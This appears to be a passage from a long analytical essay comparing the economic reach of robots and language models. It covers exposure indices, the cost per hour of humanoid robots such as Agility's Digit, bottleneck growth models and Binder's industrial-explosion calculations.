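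Sartor and colleagues grouped the occupations into 22 families and ranked them by exposure to robots. The ranking was nearly the reverse of one based on an existing index of exposure to language models, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). Construction and mining jobs were the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models, while computer and mathematical jobs were the most exposed to language models and near the bottom for robots.

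Exposure to robots is also higher in worse-paid jobs. The average score falls from 0.23 in the lowest-paid twentieth of occupations to −0.65 in the highest-paid twentieth. It varies more with education, falling from 0.85 in jobs that require the least schooling to −1.22 in those that require the most.

Only 18% of workers are in industries that are highly exposed to robots, against 43% for AI. Sartor and colleagues count an industry as highly exposed if it scores more than half a standard deviation above the average industry, on a scale they set separately for each technology, so these figures don't show that AI can do more than twice as much of people's work as robots can. The AI figure is higher because the industries near the top of the AI list employ more people. Schools and hospitals, which are very large employers, score low for robots.

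Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound because they ignored cost, reliability, regulation and anything else that might stop an employer from using a robot, and told the language model to assume the robot already had the capability in question. They also treated the capabilities as separable, so the index can't represent a job such as plumbing, where a robot would have to crawl under a sink, feel for a nut and work out what is wrong in the same visit.

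They say as well that readers should treat the index as a ranking. Language models that judge jobs tend to get the order right and the level wrong. When seven people rated 50 of the pairs for comparison, Sartor and colleagues found the same problem. A second language model gave higher ratings on average than the first but ranked the occupations almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. (Strictly, a ranking has no level and so can't be an upper bound on anything. What Sartor and colleagues mean is that a high place on the list shows where robots could matter, and that many jobs near the top may see few robots.)

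The two studies disagree most clearly about repair work. Sartor and colleagues give installation and repair jobs a high score of 0.92, while Legate-Yang and Massenkoff put general repair among the jobs that robots can hardly do. Both can be right, because repair involves many kinds of activity that roboticists are working on, but today's robots are bad at it. Improvement at repair would therefore be one sign that learned controllers can handle variety.

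### Hours and pay

The 46% is a share of hours, and an hour of physical work usually pays less than an hour at a desk. If it paid 70% as much on average, to take an illustrative figure, physical work would account for about 37% of all pay. At 60% the share would be 34%, and at 80% it would be 41%. Some physical work, such as surgery and flying airliners, pays very well, but physical work's share of pay is almost certainly lower than its share of hours.

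Counting hours or wages doesn't show that physical AI matters more than generative AI. If robots and language models together can reach 80% of working time and robots can reach 34%, then language models can reach at least 46% that robots can't, and those hours are generally better paid. Advocates of the economic claim need a further argument, for example that physical output will limit the whole economy once software does the rest of the work.

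They could reply that software, too, is used for fewer tasks than it could do. Anthropic found that language models could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but that people were using Claude for only 33% of them. The gap is even larger for robots, as we should expect, because robots also have to be manufactured and delivered.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that robots are cheaper than people for 0.3% of job tasks, about a hundredth of the work robots can do.

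This result partly reflects which tasks were surveyed. Where robots became clearly cheaper, as in welding car bodies, manufacturers switched long ago, and people now rarely do those tasks. A survey of present jobs therefore mostly covers tasks that robots haven't taken over. The 0.3% suggests that few employers are missing a chance to save money with robots, but it doesn't show that robots are a bad investment in general. Factories keep buying them in large numbers.

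최 gives two examples from the study. Robots can do 97% of the work in packing, one of the occupations where they can compete on cost. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

To compare a robot with a worker, an employer needs to know what the robot costs for each hour of human work it replaces:

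cost per hour replaced = (K/L + U + S) / (H × v)

The numerator is the robot's yearly cost. K is the price plus installation, L is the working life in years, U is the yearly cost of upkeep, including energy and software, and S is the yearly cost of the people who supervise it. The denominator is the hours of human work the robot replaces in a year. H is the hours the robot works in a year, excluding time spent charging, broken or waiting for work. Its speed relative to a person is v, so a robot half as fast as a person has v = 0.5. Only work done properly should count towards v, so a lower success rate reduces v.

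Published estimates of what a robot costs run from $2 an hour to more than $35. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, written with a venture investor, explains how they differ. The $2 estimate, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers only energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance. It leaves out the machine itself (K) and does not list supervision. The bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12. The figure of more than $35 comes from early industrial deployments. Minevich attributes the high costs of such deployments to robots that stand idle much of the time and need a lot of supervision.

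Agility Robotics has published the most complete prices, because it had to file them with the US securities regulator before merging with a listed company. A customer would pay about $200,000 for the next version of Digit, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Over a five-year life, the robot would cost about $400,000, or $80,000 a year.

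Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30 an hour including benefits and taxes. A robot that replaces one such worker for a single shift of 2,000 hours a year costs $40 an hour, and over two shifts it costs $20. Minevich puts the break-even point at about 2,700 hours a year. Those figures assume that Digit works as fast as a person, but JPMorgan estimates that about two humanoids are needed to match one worker's output. The Robot Report quotes an Agility executive as saying that customers using an earlier version of Digit got two robots' worth of work while a third robot charged. If the next version also spends a third of its time charging, it can work at most 5,840 hours a year.

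| Hours the robot works in a year | Cost per hour replaced, at human speed | At half human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $40 | $80 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20 | $40 |
| 5,840 (around the clock, less charging) | $14 | $27 |

The same robot at the same price therefore costs from $14 to $80 per hour of human work it replaces. At half speed, it is cheaper than the $30-an-hour worker only if the employer has work for it day and night.

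Customers can also rent a Digit for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Over five years that costs $535,000, a third more than buying. Renting raises the break-even point to nearly 3,600 hours a year at human speed. But Agility keeps ownership of the robot, so the customer isn't left with an obsolete machine if a better one comes out.

None of these figures includes the customer's own staff. If a worker paid $30 an hour has to look after four robots, supervision costs $7.50 per robot per hour. A robot working at half human speed takes two hours to do an hour of human work, so supervision costs $15 for each hour of labour replaced, or half the worker's wage. If the worker can look after only two such robots, supervision costs as much as the labour replaced, and the customer would save nothing even if the robots were free.

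Agility's prices are also plans more than results, and the company warns that actual prices and hours of use could differ. It had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. Its robots had worked 65,000 hours at nine customer sites by September 2026, about as much as 32 full-time employees work in a year.

### A payback of six weeks or fifteen years

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the best-known case for very cheap robot labour among the growth theorists' arguments. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and can do the work of a person who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it works around the clock.

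The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the price and speed assumed. Suppose the robot costs $120,000 installed and works at a quarter of human speed. Each hour of its work is worth $7.50, so it needs 16,000 hours to earn back its price, or nearly two years of nonstop work. Quadrupling the price and cutting the speed to a quarter makes the payback period sixteen times as long.

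Unlike Binder's example, the table includes the $36,000 a year that Agility plans to charge for software and maintenance, and the time Digit spends recharging. In every row, the robot works unsupervised and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour.

| Robot | Hours worked in a year | Yearly upkeep | Time to earn back its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, human speed | 8,760 | none | 6 weeks |
| $30,000, human speed, one 40-hour shift a week | 2,080 | none | 6 months |
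| $120,000, quarter speed | 8,760 | none | 1.8 years |
| $120,000, quarter speed | 8,760 | $36,000 | 4 years |
| $120,000, quarter speed | 5,840 | $36,000 | 15 years |

A robot that lasts five years would never pay for itself in the last case. The second row matters because many employers don't have enough of the same work to keep a robot busy around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so a robot working nonstop at human speed replaces about four full-time employees. Some work also can't be done ahead of time, such as washing a restaurant's dishes.

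Binder would not accept that the lower rows describe the future. He considers what happens if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, and he assumes that such an AI could also control a robot well. He expects a humanoid robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars if built at car-industry volumes, because it uses much the same parts as a car. His examples are a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree, which costs about $13,500, and Tesla's adult-sized Optimus, which has a reported target price of $20,000.

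Much of the gap between Binder's six weeks and Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's 0.3% comes from considering different robots. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff compared people with existing robots, including what it takes to automate the climbing and carrying around a weld. Binder describes a robot that nobody can buy yet. His reasoning holds if such a robot becomes available, and it explains why investors would then pour money into robots, but it gives an employer in 2026 no reason to expect a six-week payback.

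Binder's hardware price also depends on volume. Agility plans to deploy about 800 of its new robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035, according to Crowe. A large car factory builds 25,000 cars in a few months. If humanoid makers stay at Agility's scale, they won't get car-industry prices. Tesla plans to build robots on the scale Binder has in mind, but it hasn't done so yet.

In poorer countries, robots are less likely to be cheaper than workers. More of the work there is physical, since a larger share of people farm, build and carry things for a living. But manufacturers sell robots on a world market, while wages vary enormously between countries. Against a worker who costs $5 an hour, Agility's $80,000-a-year robot would have to replace 16,000 hours of work a year to break even, and a year has only 8,760. Even if it ran every hour at human speed, its total cost over five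 years would have to fall from $400,000 to below $219,000. Small farms and street workshops are also less orderly than the settings today's robots need.

Whether a robot is cheaper than a worker depends on more than wages. China has much lower wages than the United States, yet its factories install more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Its large factories can keep a robot in use by repeating the same task over several shifts, and buyers can choose from many domestic suppliers. The poorest countries mostly lack both advantages, so cheap robots are more likely to affect them first through competition from foreign factories than by replacing local workers.

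### Whether past prices are a fair guide

Choi reports that robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff calculate that if this continues, robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people at 10% of job tasks.

Forty years of 3% reductions would bring prices down to about 30% of their present level. The forecast combines an estimate of how many tasks robots would be competitive for at that price with a guess about when prices will fall that far. The date is much less certain. If prices fell by 10% a year, they would reach that level in under 12 years. IDC's figures show that the average price of a humanoid fell by about 19% in the most recent year, and at that pace it would take less than six. According to 최, though, a 20% price cut would make robots competitive for only 0.8% of working hours.

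There are good reasons to think that robot prices will fall faster than the historical 3% a year. The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. Suppose that percentage is 20% for robots. The number of industrial robots in use has taken just under seven years to double, and a 20% fall every seven years is about 3% a year. If that is roughly what happened, prices fell slowly because the industry grew slowly, and a product whose total output doubled every year would get 20% cheaper each year. The match with the historical figure may be a coincidence, since the number of robots in use is only a rough proxy for the number ever built. Even so, the example shows why the price trend of a mature product can mislead when applied to a new one.

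An average price also hides differences between kinds of robot. Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, tracked changes in the cost of acquiring robots from Japan and analysed them by occupation, because robots do specific tasks. Cheaper welding arms don't help a warehouse that needs picking robots. Similarly, IDC's average for humanoids can fall because buyers choose smaller and simpler models, such as child-sized robots that dance at exhibitions, even if robots that can lift a crate get no cheaper.

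The price of the machine is also only part of the cost. If Agility gave the robot away, a customer would still pay $20,000 for deployment and $180,000 for five years of software and maintenance, half of the original $400,000. Cheaper hardware alone therefore could not bring the cost of a Digit down to 30% of its present level. For ordinary industrial robots, Sartor and colleagues cite earlier research that found deployment cost and integration time to be major barriers relative to the cost of the hardware, along with the skill needed to program and maintain the system.

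Physical AI is supposed to reduce those costs. If a customer could show a robot a new task in an afternoon, instead of paying engineers to program it for weeks, installation would become much cheaper even if the price of the arm stayed the same. Better control would also raise v. Doubling a robot's speed at the same yearly cost halves the cost of each hour of labor it replaces. Yearly reductions of 3% would take about 23 years to do the same, even if they applied to the total cost. Past robot prices can't show whether that will happen, because most of those robots replayed fixed programs and their speed barely changed over their years of service.

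## Why automating thinking alone can leave output limited by physical work

Language models can be applied to more working hours than robots can, and those hours are better paid. People who still expect physical AI to matter more usually argue from bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary part of production, and it limits output however fast the rest becomes. Suppose a builder spends four weeks on the drawings, permits and orders for a house and sixteen weeks putting it up. Software that did all the paperwork in a minute would cut the job from twenty weeks to sixteen, so the builder could finish 25% more houses a year. After that, the builder could raise output further by speeding up the bricklaying but not by improving the software.

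### A model with two kinds of work

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives total output from the amount of each input. Let C be the amount of thinking work and P the amount of physical work, and set both to 1 for today's economy. A simple formula for output Y is

Y = 1 / (a/C + (1 − a)/P),

where a is the weight of thinking work. Physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours, so let a = 0.54. Output today is then 1. If AI supplies unlimited thinking, a/C shrinks to nothing and output rises to 1/0.46, or about 2.2 times today's level. Most of that gain comes early, since ten times as much thinking already raises output 1.9 times. An economy with twice the output would be far richer, but no further improvement in language models could take it past 2.2.

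The formula also limits output when only physical work is automated. Unlimited physical work with today's amount of thinking raises output to 1/0.54, or about 1.9 times its current level, because robots that could build anything would still need designs and decisions. This limit is slightly lower than the one for software alone. Unlimited amounts of both remove the limit.

The bottleneck argument supports prioritising physical automation only if AI automates thinking first. In today's economy, doubling physical work would raise output by 30%, while doubling thinking work would raise it by 37%. Once thinking is unlimited, doubling physical work doubles output. This gives investors a reason to value robots more highly than today's economy would justify, but only if they expect language models to keep improving rather than stall before they can run an office.

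AI is still some way from the first ceiling. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) used language models to classify nearly 24,000 pieces of work by how much reasoning and physical contact they need and whether rules restrict the use of AI. They estimate that 40.2% of US labour time goes to purely digital work that current AI can reason about and that no professional standard or law protects. They tested whether AI could halve the time a task takes. Halving the time spent on this work would raise output by about 25% in this model. Professional standards and laws keep AI out of almost all of another 19.6% of labour time, and neither better software nor better robots would remove those barriers.

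### When office workers change jobs

The figure of 2.2 assumes that office workers stop working once AI does their jobs, but they could drive lorries or lay bricks instead. If they all moved into physical jobs and were as good at them as the people already in them, the economy would have 2.17 times as much physical work. Output would be 2.17/0.46, or 4.7 times today's. If only half of them moved, or if all moved but were half as productive, output would be about 3.5 times today's. If robots were unlimited instead, retraining every physical worker for office work would likewise raise output, to 3.4 times today's.

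Moving workers into physical jobs therefore raises the limit on output a long way but doesn't remove it. Once everyone does physical work, output can grow only as fast as physical workers become more numerous or more productive. The calculation also overstates the gain, because extra workers need extra equipment. A second driver for each excavator allows a night shift, but once the machine is running day and night, more drivers add nothing. AI that guided inexperienced workers through a job could shorten their training, but they would still need more equipment.

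### How easily one kind of work replaces the other

All these numbers depend on how well thinking can stand in for physical work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, σ is the percentage by which producers raise the ratio of thinking to physical work they use. At σ = 0 they need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The formula above has σ = 0.5. In general, making one kind of work unlimited multiplies output by

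(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is that work's share of total cost. The gain becomes infinite as σ approaches 1.

Because s is a share of cost, pay is a better guide to it than hours. Physical work accounts for 46% of hours but only 37% of pay at the illustrative pay ratio of 70% used earlier. The table shows the economy's output as a multiple of today's, assuming nobody changes jobs.

| σ | Unlimited thinking, weighted by hours | Unlimited physical work, weighted by hours | Unlimited thinking, weighted by pay | Unlimited physical work, weighted by pay |
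|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 10 | 2.9 |

Measuring the two kinds of work by pay makes automated thinking look better and automated physical work look worse, but the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, matters much more. At a σ of 0.3, unlimited thinking is worth less than a few decades of ordinary growth, while at 0.7 it would transform the economy. Substitution also tends to get easier with time, because companies redesign what they sell. A video call can replace a flight, and better planning lets a haulier deliver the same goods in fewer trips, but dinner and a new roof have no such substitute.

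### Weak links

The formula for the gain comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call necessary tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits output. In their scenario, if AI did an unlimited amount of the cognitive work that now earns a third of GDP, output would rise by 18% if σ is 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50% if it is 0.5.

These gains are much smaller than those in the table because the two-input model leaves out capital, while Jones and Tonetti include it and hold it fixed. Capital, such as machines and buildings, earns about a third of GDP. If thinking earns 54% of labour income and labour earns two-thirds of GDP, unlimited thinking raises output by 56% at σ = 0.5, and unlimited physical work raises it by 44%. The ceiling of 2.2 is therefore somewhat high for an economy that can't quickly build more factories.

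The evidence for a low σ is indirect. Most of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that substitution between tasks must be harder still, because those estimates include the gain from handing tasks over to machines. They also note that computers' share of income in US private business has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's simpler observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s but does not make its owner 100 million times as productive.

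The computer example supports the general idea of weak links better than it supports a particular forecast for AI. Computers made calculation cheap, but a person at a desk still had to decide what to calculate, and that person became the weak link. AI that can do the desk job removes that link. The most important number here is how well thinking substitutes for physical work, and neither this history nor the estimates for capital and labour measure it.

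Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the US would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, meaning growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. On the tasks they took over, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did on theirs. Both results depend on how fast companies automated tasks, which the economists estimated by asking ChatGPT. If companies actually automated tasks half as fast, the machines' minimum advantage falls to 0.1 percentage points a year.

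Their forecasts vary just as widely. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and the model predicts infinite income before 2060, provided no essential task still needs a person. If 5% of tasks always need a person, an unlimited supply of the other 95% raises output only about 3.6 times when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Their examples of work that people will probably still do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, both of which require someone to be there.

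Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to whether they regard weak links as a serious constraint. In a blog post on the same model, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones does. They disagree more about timing than about the model. Much of the disagreement is over how soon robots can do the last physical tasks, which cannot be determined from growth theory or the record of language models.

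The weak-link argument also implies that some of the worst dangers of AI could arrive well before most of its economic benefits, and without physical AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the links, but an attacker has to damage only one. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before any robot can wire a house.

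### Moravec's paradox and the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a distant future in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. Some of this is bottleneck work, such as feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The rest is supplementary work, such as literature, design and customer support, which can stay fixed while everything else grows. He concludes that as computing power increases, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, output grows in step with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages don't fall to zero, because a worker still saves the computing power needed to do the same job.

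Much of the work on Restrepo's list of bottlenecks is physical. He assumes that computers will control machines where a task requires them, and he treats computing power as a bundle of computation and energy. These assumptions are reasonable in a theory about the very long run, but they leave out the difficulty of building and running the machines, and computation and energy can't do physical work without machines.

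Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, tries to account for the difficulty of automating physical work. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers tend to be good at what people find hard, such as mathematics, and bad at what people find easy, such as crossing a cluttered room and picking up a cup. A common explanation is that evolution refined walking, seeing and grasping over millions of years, so people do these very complicated things without noticing, while mathematics is recent and people are not especially good at it. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used this idea and related ones to rank American jobs by their exposure to AI. Management and science were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least.

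Bara expresses the paradox as a difference in how much computation thinking and physical work require. In his numerical example, a computer needs 10¹⁴ operations to replace an hour of thinking and 10²¹, or ten million times as many, to replace an hour of physical work. With computing capacity growing by about 22% a year in the example, AI can do all the thinking after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

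The 92-year figure comes from a unit error. Bara puts the world total at 10²² operations a year, but the estimate he starts from is 10²² a second, which is about 32 million times as many. With only that error corrected, AI could do all the thinking immediately and all the physical work after about six years.

The six-year estimate is no more reliable. In the example, the whole world's computing power serves only a billion hours of work a year, which is the work of half a million full-time workers. With three billion workers, the wait would be about 49 years. But Bara assumes that the number of operations per task stays constant. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance in maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the computing needed for physical work only halved each year, the wait would fall from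 49 years to 11.

Bara's figure of 10²¹ operations an hour also looks high compared with what robots use now. If the four-billion-parameter network in Physical Intelligence's π0.7 processes about 2,000 pieces of image and text each time it plans new movements, an hour of control takes very roughly 10¹⁷ operations, several thousand times fewer than Bara assumes. π0.7 can't do most of what a person can, but its developers mainly need more data and better reliability, and their customers would also need affordable hardware. Computing cost is therefore a poor way to predict when robots will take over physical work.

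Another problem with using Bara's model to support the bottleneck argument is that its formula for output has σ = 1, so output has no ceiling. In his example, output would still grow by about 10% a year if people did all the physical work forever and computing grew by 20% a year. Physical workers would keep half of all income, which is his main point, but their work wouldn't cap output.

### The case that automating thought matters more

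The two-input model treats thinking as an input to today's production, but some thinking changes how goods are made. An engineer who designs a better crane lets every crane driver lift more, so research also makes physical work more productive. If AI researchers made physical workers 7% more productive every year, output would double about every ten years after thinking became unlimited, even if robots replaced no one.

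AI systems that do research might also solve robotics. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the common argument that a superintelligence could work out how to build robots as capable as people. Robotics seems well suited to this because much of what robots lack is better control software. Language models already help to program and supervise robots. If this continues, automated thinking will arrive first and lead to physical automation. A government might then eventually get more robots by subsidising AI systems that do research than by subsidising robot factories.

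Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, challenges the first part of this case. They estimate that public and private research account for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while more capital per worker accounts for about half. American employers also spend around 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. An AI that could do everything would therefore create more value in ordinary jobs than in laboratories. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes how much this would change the usual account, in which AI first automates its own research and very fast industrial growth follows.

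The 20% figure probably understates what research contributes. When a haulier buys a better lorry, this accounting credits much of the gain to capital, although someone had to invent it. Without new designs, companies would eventually run out of machines worth buying. The figure also reflects a limited supply of human researchers, and AI could greatly expand the research workforce. Erdil and Barnett consider an alternative estimate that credits research with all growth in total factor productivity. It implies that 1% more research spending eventually raises output by about 0.3%. If this relationship held at any scale, a hundredfold increase in research would raise output about fourfold, well above the ceiling of 2.2.

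Physical work can also limit research. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks in the official description of a medical scientist's job and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. AI research needs little laboratory work, but it does need experiments on computer chips, which have to be manufactured. If ideas and experiments substitute for each other as poorly as labour and capital do in US manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.7, progress in software alone would stall before making AI ten times as efficient.

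Physical work also limits robotics research. Handling objects is hard to simulate, so researchers have to build robot hands, test them until they wear out, and build better ones. AI could still speed this work up a great deal, and probably will before general-purpose robots are common. Automated thinking would then have set off much of the physical automation, but the supply of machines would still limit how quickly output grew, so both sides could be right.

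### What researchers have measured

The best-known measurement of how robots affect productivity comes from *Robots at Work* (2018), in which Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that the growing use of industrial robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. That is a large effect for machines that mostly repeated fixed movements in a few industries, but it is far below the growth that advocates of physical AI now predict.

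For generative AI, there is better evidence about single tasks than about whole economies. Schaal describes an early experiment in which ChatGPT substantially cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks and improved the quality of their work. Jones and Tonetti cite two 2024 forecasts of how much such gains might add to annual productivity growth over a decade. Daron Acemoglu expected less than 0.1 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.7. The measured effect of industrial robots falls between the two, but it is for output per hour, while the forecasts are for total factor productivity. Both forecasts also predate the current generation of models.

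Science offers a more direct test of the bottleneck argument, because scientists use AI heavily and many must also run physical experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

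This is what the bottleneck model predicts, but the survey can't show how much more science gets done. The scientists estimated their own time savings, and online recruitment may have attracted keen users of AI. A longer list of hypotheses may also include worse ones. The new bottleneck is also only partly physical. Of the scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking what the AI produced. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats checking AI-generated ideas as the new constraint. AI has advanced mathematics much faster than drug discovery because mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, while biologists have to make a protein and test it in a living system.

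*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of academics who use ChatGPT, found that 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how large the gains could become, as scenarios rather than forecasts. In statistics and computer science, present AI could roughly double research output, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15 or 16 times, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). In the two-input model with σ = 0.5, a ceiling that high would mean only 6 or 7% of the work was physical. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

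Automated laboratories could raise those lower ceilings, but few scientists can use them yet. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry experiments, that animal experiments are much harder to automate, and that the cost can be prohibitive.

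## What would follow if robots could build more robots

In all the bottleneck models, production is limited because physical work needs people and the number of people hardly changes. Machines have never removed this limit. A haulage company gains nothing from a second lorry, however cheap, if it can't find a second driver. As Binder puts it, "you cannot manufacture new workers". But if robots could do all the work of making robots, including the mining, smelting, building and power generation behind it, companies could manufacture workers too, and production could grow as fast as the machines could copy themselves. Researchers call this an industrial explosion.

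The strongest form of the economic claim for physical AI is that robots could build more robots. Automating thinking alone would raise output towards a ceiling, but industry that reproduced itself would raise the growth rate and keep it high until something other than labour ran short. This would require much better robots than anyone has in 2026, though no single robot would need to be able to build a copy of itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for the think tank Forethought, describes sets of factories full of different machines, each making parts for others, that can reproduce only as a group.

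### Growth with a single good

The arithmetic is easiest in an economy that makes one good and uses it for everything: raw material, machinery and robots. Producing one unit a year takes k units of machinery. Production uses up a share u of output as inputs, and machinery wears out at a rate d. If yearly output is Y, the economy has kY of machinery. After paying for inputs it has (1 − u)Y left. It spends dkY of that on replacing worn machinery and adds the rest to its stock. Dividing the addition by kY gives the growth rate:

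g = (1 − u)/k − d.

With k = 1, u = 0.2 and d = 0.1, g is 0.7 a year. The doubling time of output is ln 2 / 0.7, almost exactly one year.

American industry already has roughly this much machinery for its output, yet the economy takes decades to double. Binder attributes this to a lack of workers to staff extra factories. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out capital.

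The formula leaves out consumption and construction time. If people consume half of what remains after inputs, growth falls to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and output takes 2.3 years to double. If a new machine takes L years to start work, the machines starting today date from a time when the economy was smaller, and the formula becomes

g = ((1 − u)/k) · e^(−gL) − d.

If everything is reinvested, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to 16, and a two-year delay lengthens it to about 26.

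### Binder's calculation for 402 industries

Real industries need each other's products in very different amounts. Binder takes these amounts from input-output tables, in which US government statisticians record what every industry buys from every other. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, works with 398 sectors and balances their output like this:

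x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of every sector. For each dollar of a sector's output, A gives the inputs it uses up, D the worn-out capital it has to replace, and B the capital it needs. With a single sector, A is u, D is dk and B is k, which gives the earlier formula. Binder looks for the fastest rate at which all the sectors can grow together and the mix of sectors that allows it.

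To replace the workers, he adds a robot industry and a data-centre industry. Each robot is the $30,000 machine from his payback example and replaces about four full-time employees, while each eight-chip server replaces about 130 people. The server figure relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates vary by a factor of 10,000.

The table gives the doubling time in months as Binder adds each complication to the ones above it.

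| Assumption | Machines used as much as now | Wartime-style shifts | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Buildings take six months to come into use, equipment one month | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume about half of the surplus | 36 | 26 | 15 |

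In August 2026 Binder summed this up as a doubling roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. He gave a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which is towards the fast end of the last row.

In Binder's tables, making robots and chips ten times as expensive raises the doubling time from 11 months to 18, assuming wartime-style shifts and no construction delays. That doesn't quite support his statement that such an increase would not slow growth significantly. A tenfold increase isn't especially pessimistic either. A $200,000 Digit that works at half human speed and stops to charge costs about 20 times as much as the robot in his main case, for each hour of human work it can do in a year. Mass production should close much of that gap, but his conclusion depends on that happening.

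The purchases, capital stocks and rates of wear come from official data, and Binder gets similar results for most of the 18 rich countries he checked. The method also has a respectable record. Wassily Leontief, who invented it, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was forecasting an economy much like the one in his tables. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Binder is making a judgement when he assumes that industries could keep using their 2017 mix of inputs through such a change, with a robot in place of every worker.

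An economy with that mix of industries would first have to be built. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy output would take four to five years to double, starting from the day AI could do all the work, and then a little over two years to double again. At first, machine tools and robots would be scarce, prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might well hire more people. The estimate assumes a planner who always puts investment where it speeds growth most, which real investors would not manage.

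Part 3, by contrast, gives reasons to expect faster growth. Factories without people don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They could also use less durable machines. If output doubles every year, the economy grows a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long contributes almost nothing to total output for most of its life. With such changes, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times of four to eight months. The savings on offices are a fairly safe assumption, but Binder makes rough guesses about the engineering question of how much cheaper machines would be if they didn't have to last.

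### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar begin earlier, before robots are good enough, and follow the process much further. They call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

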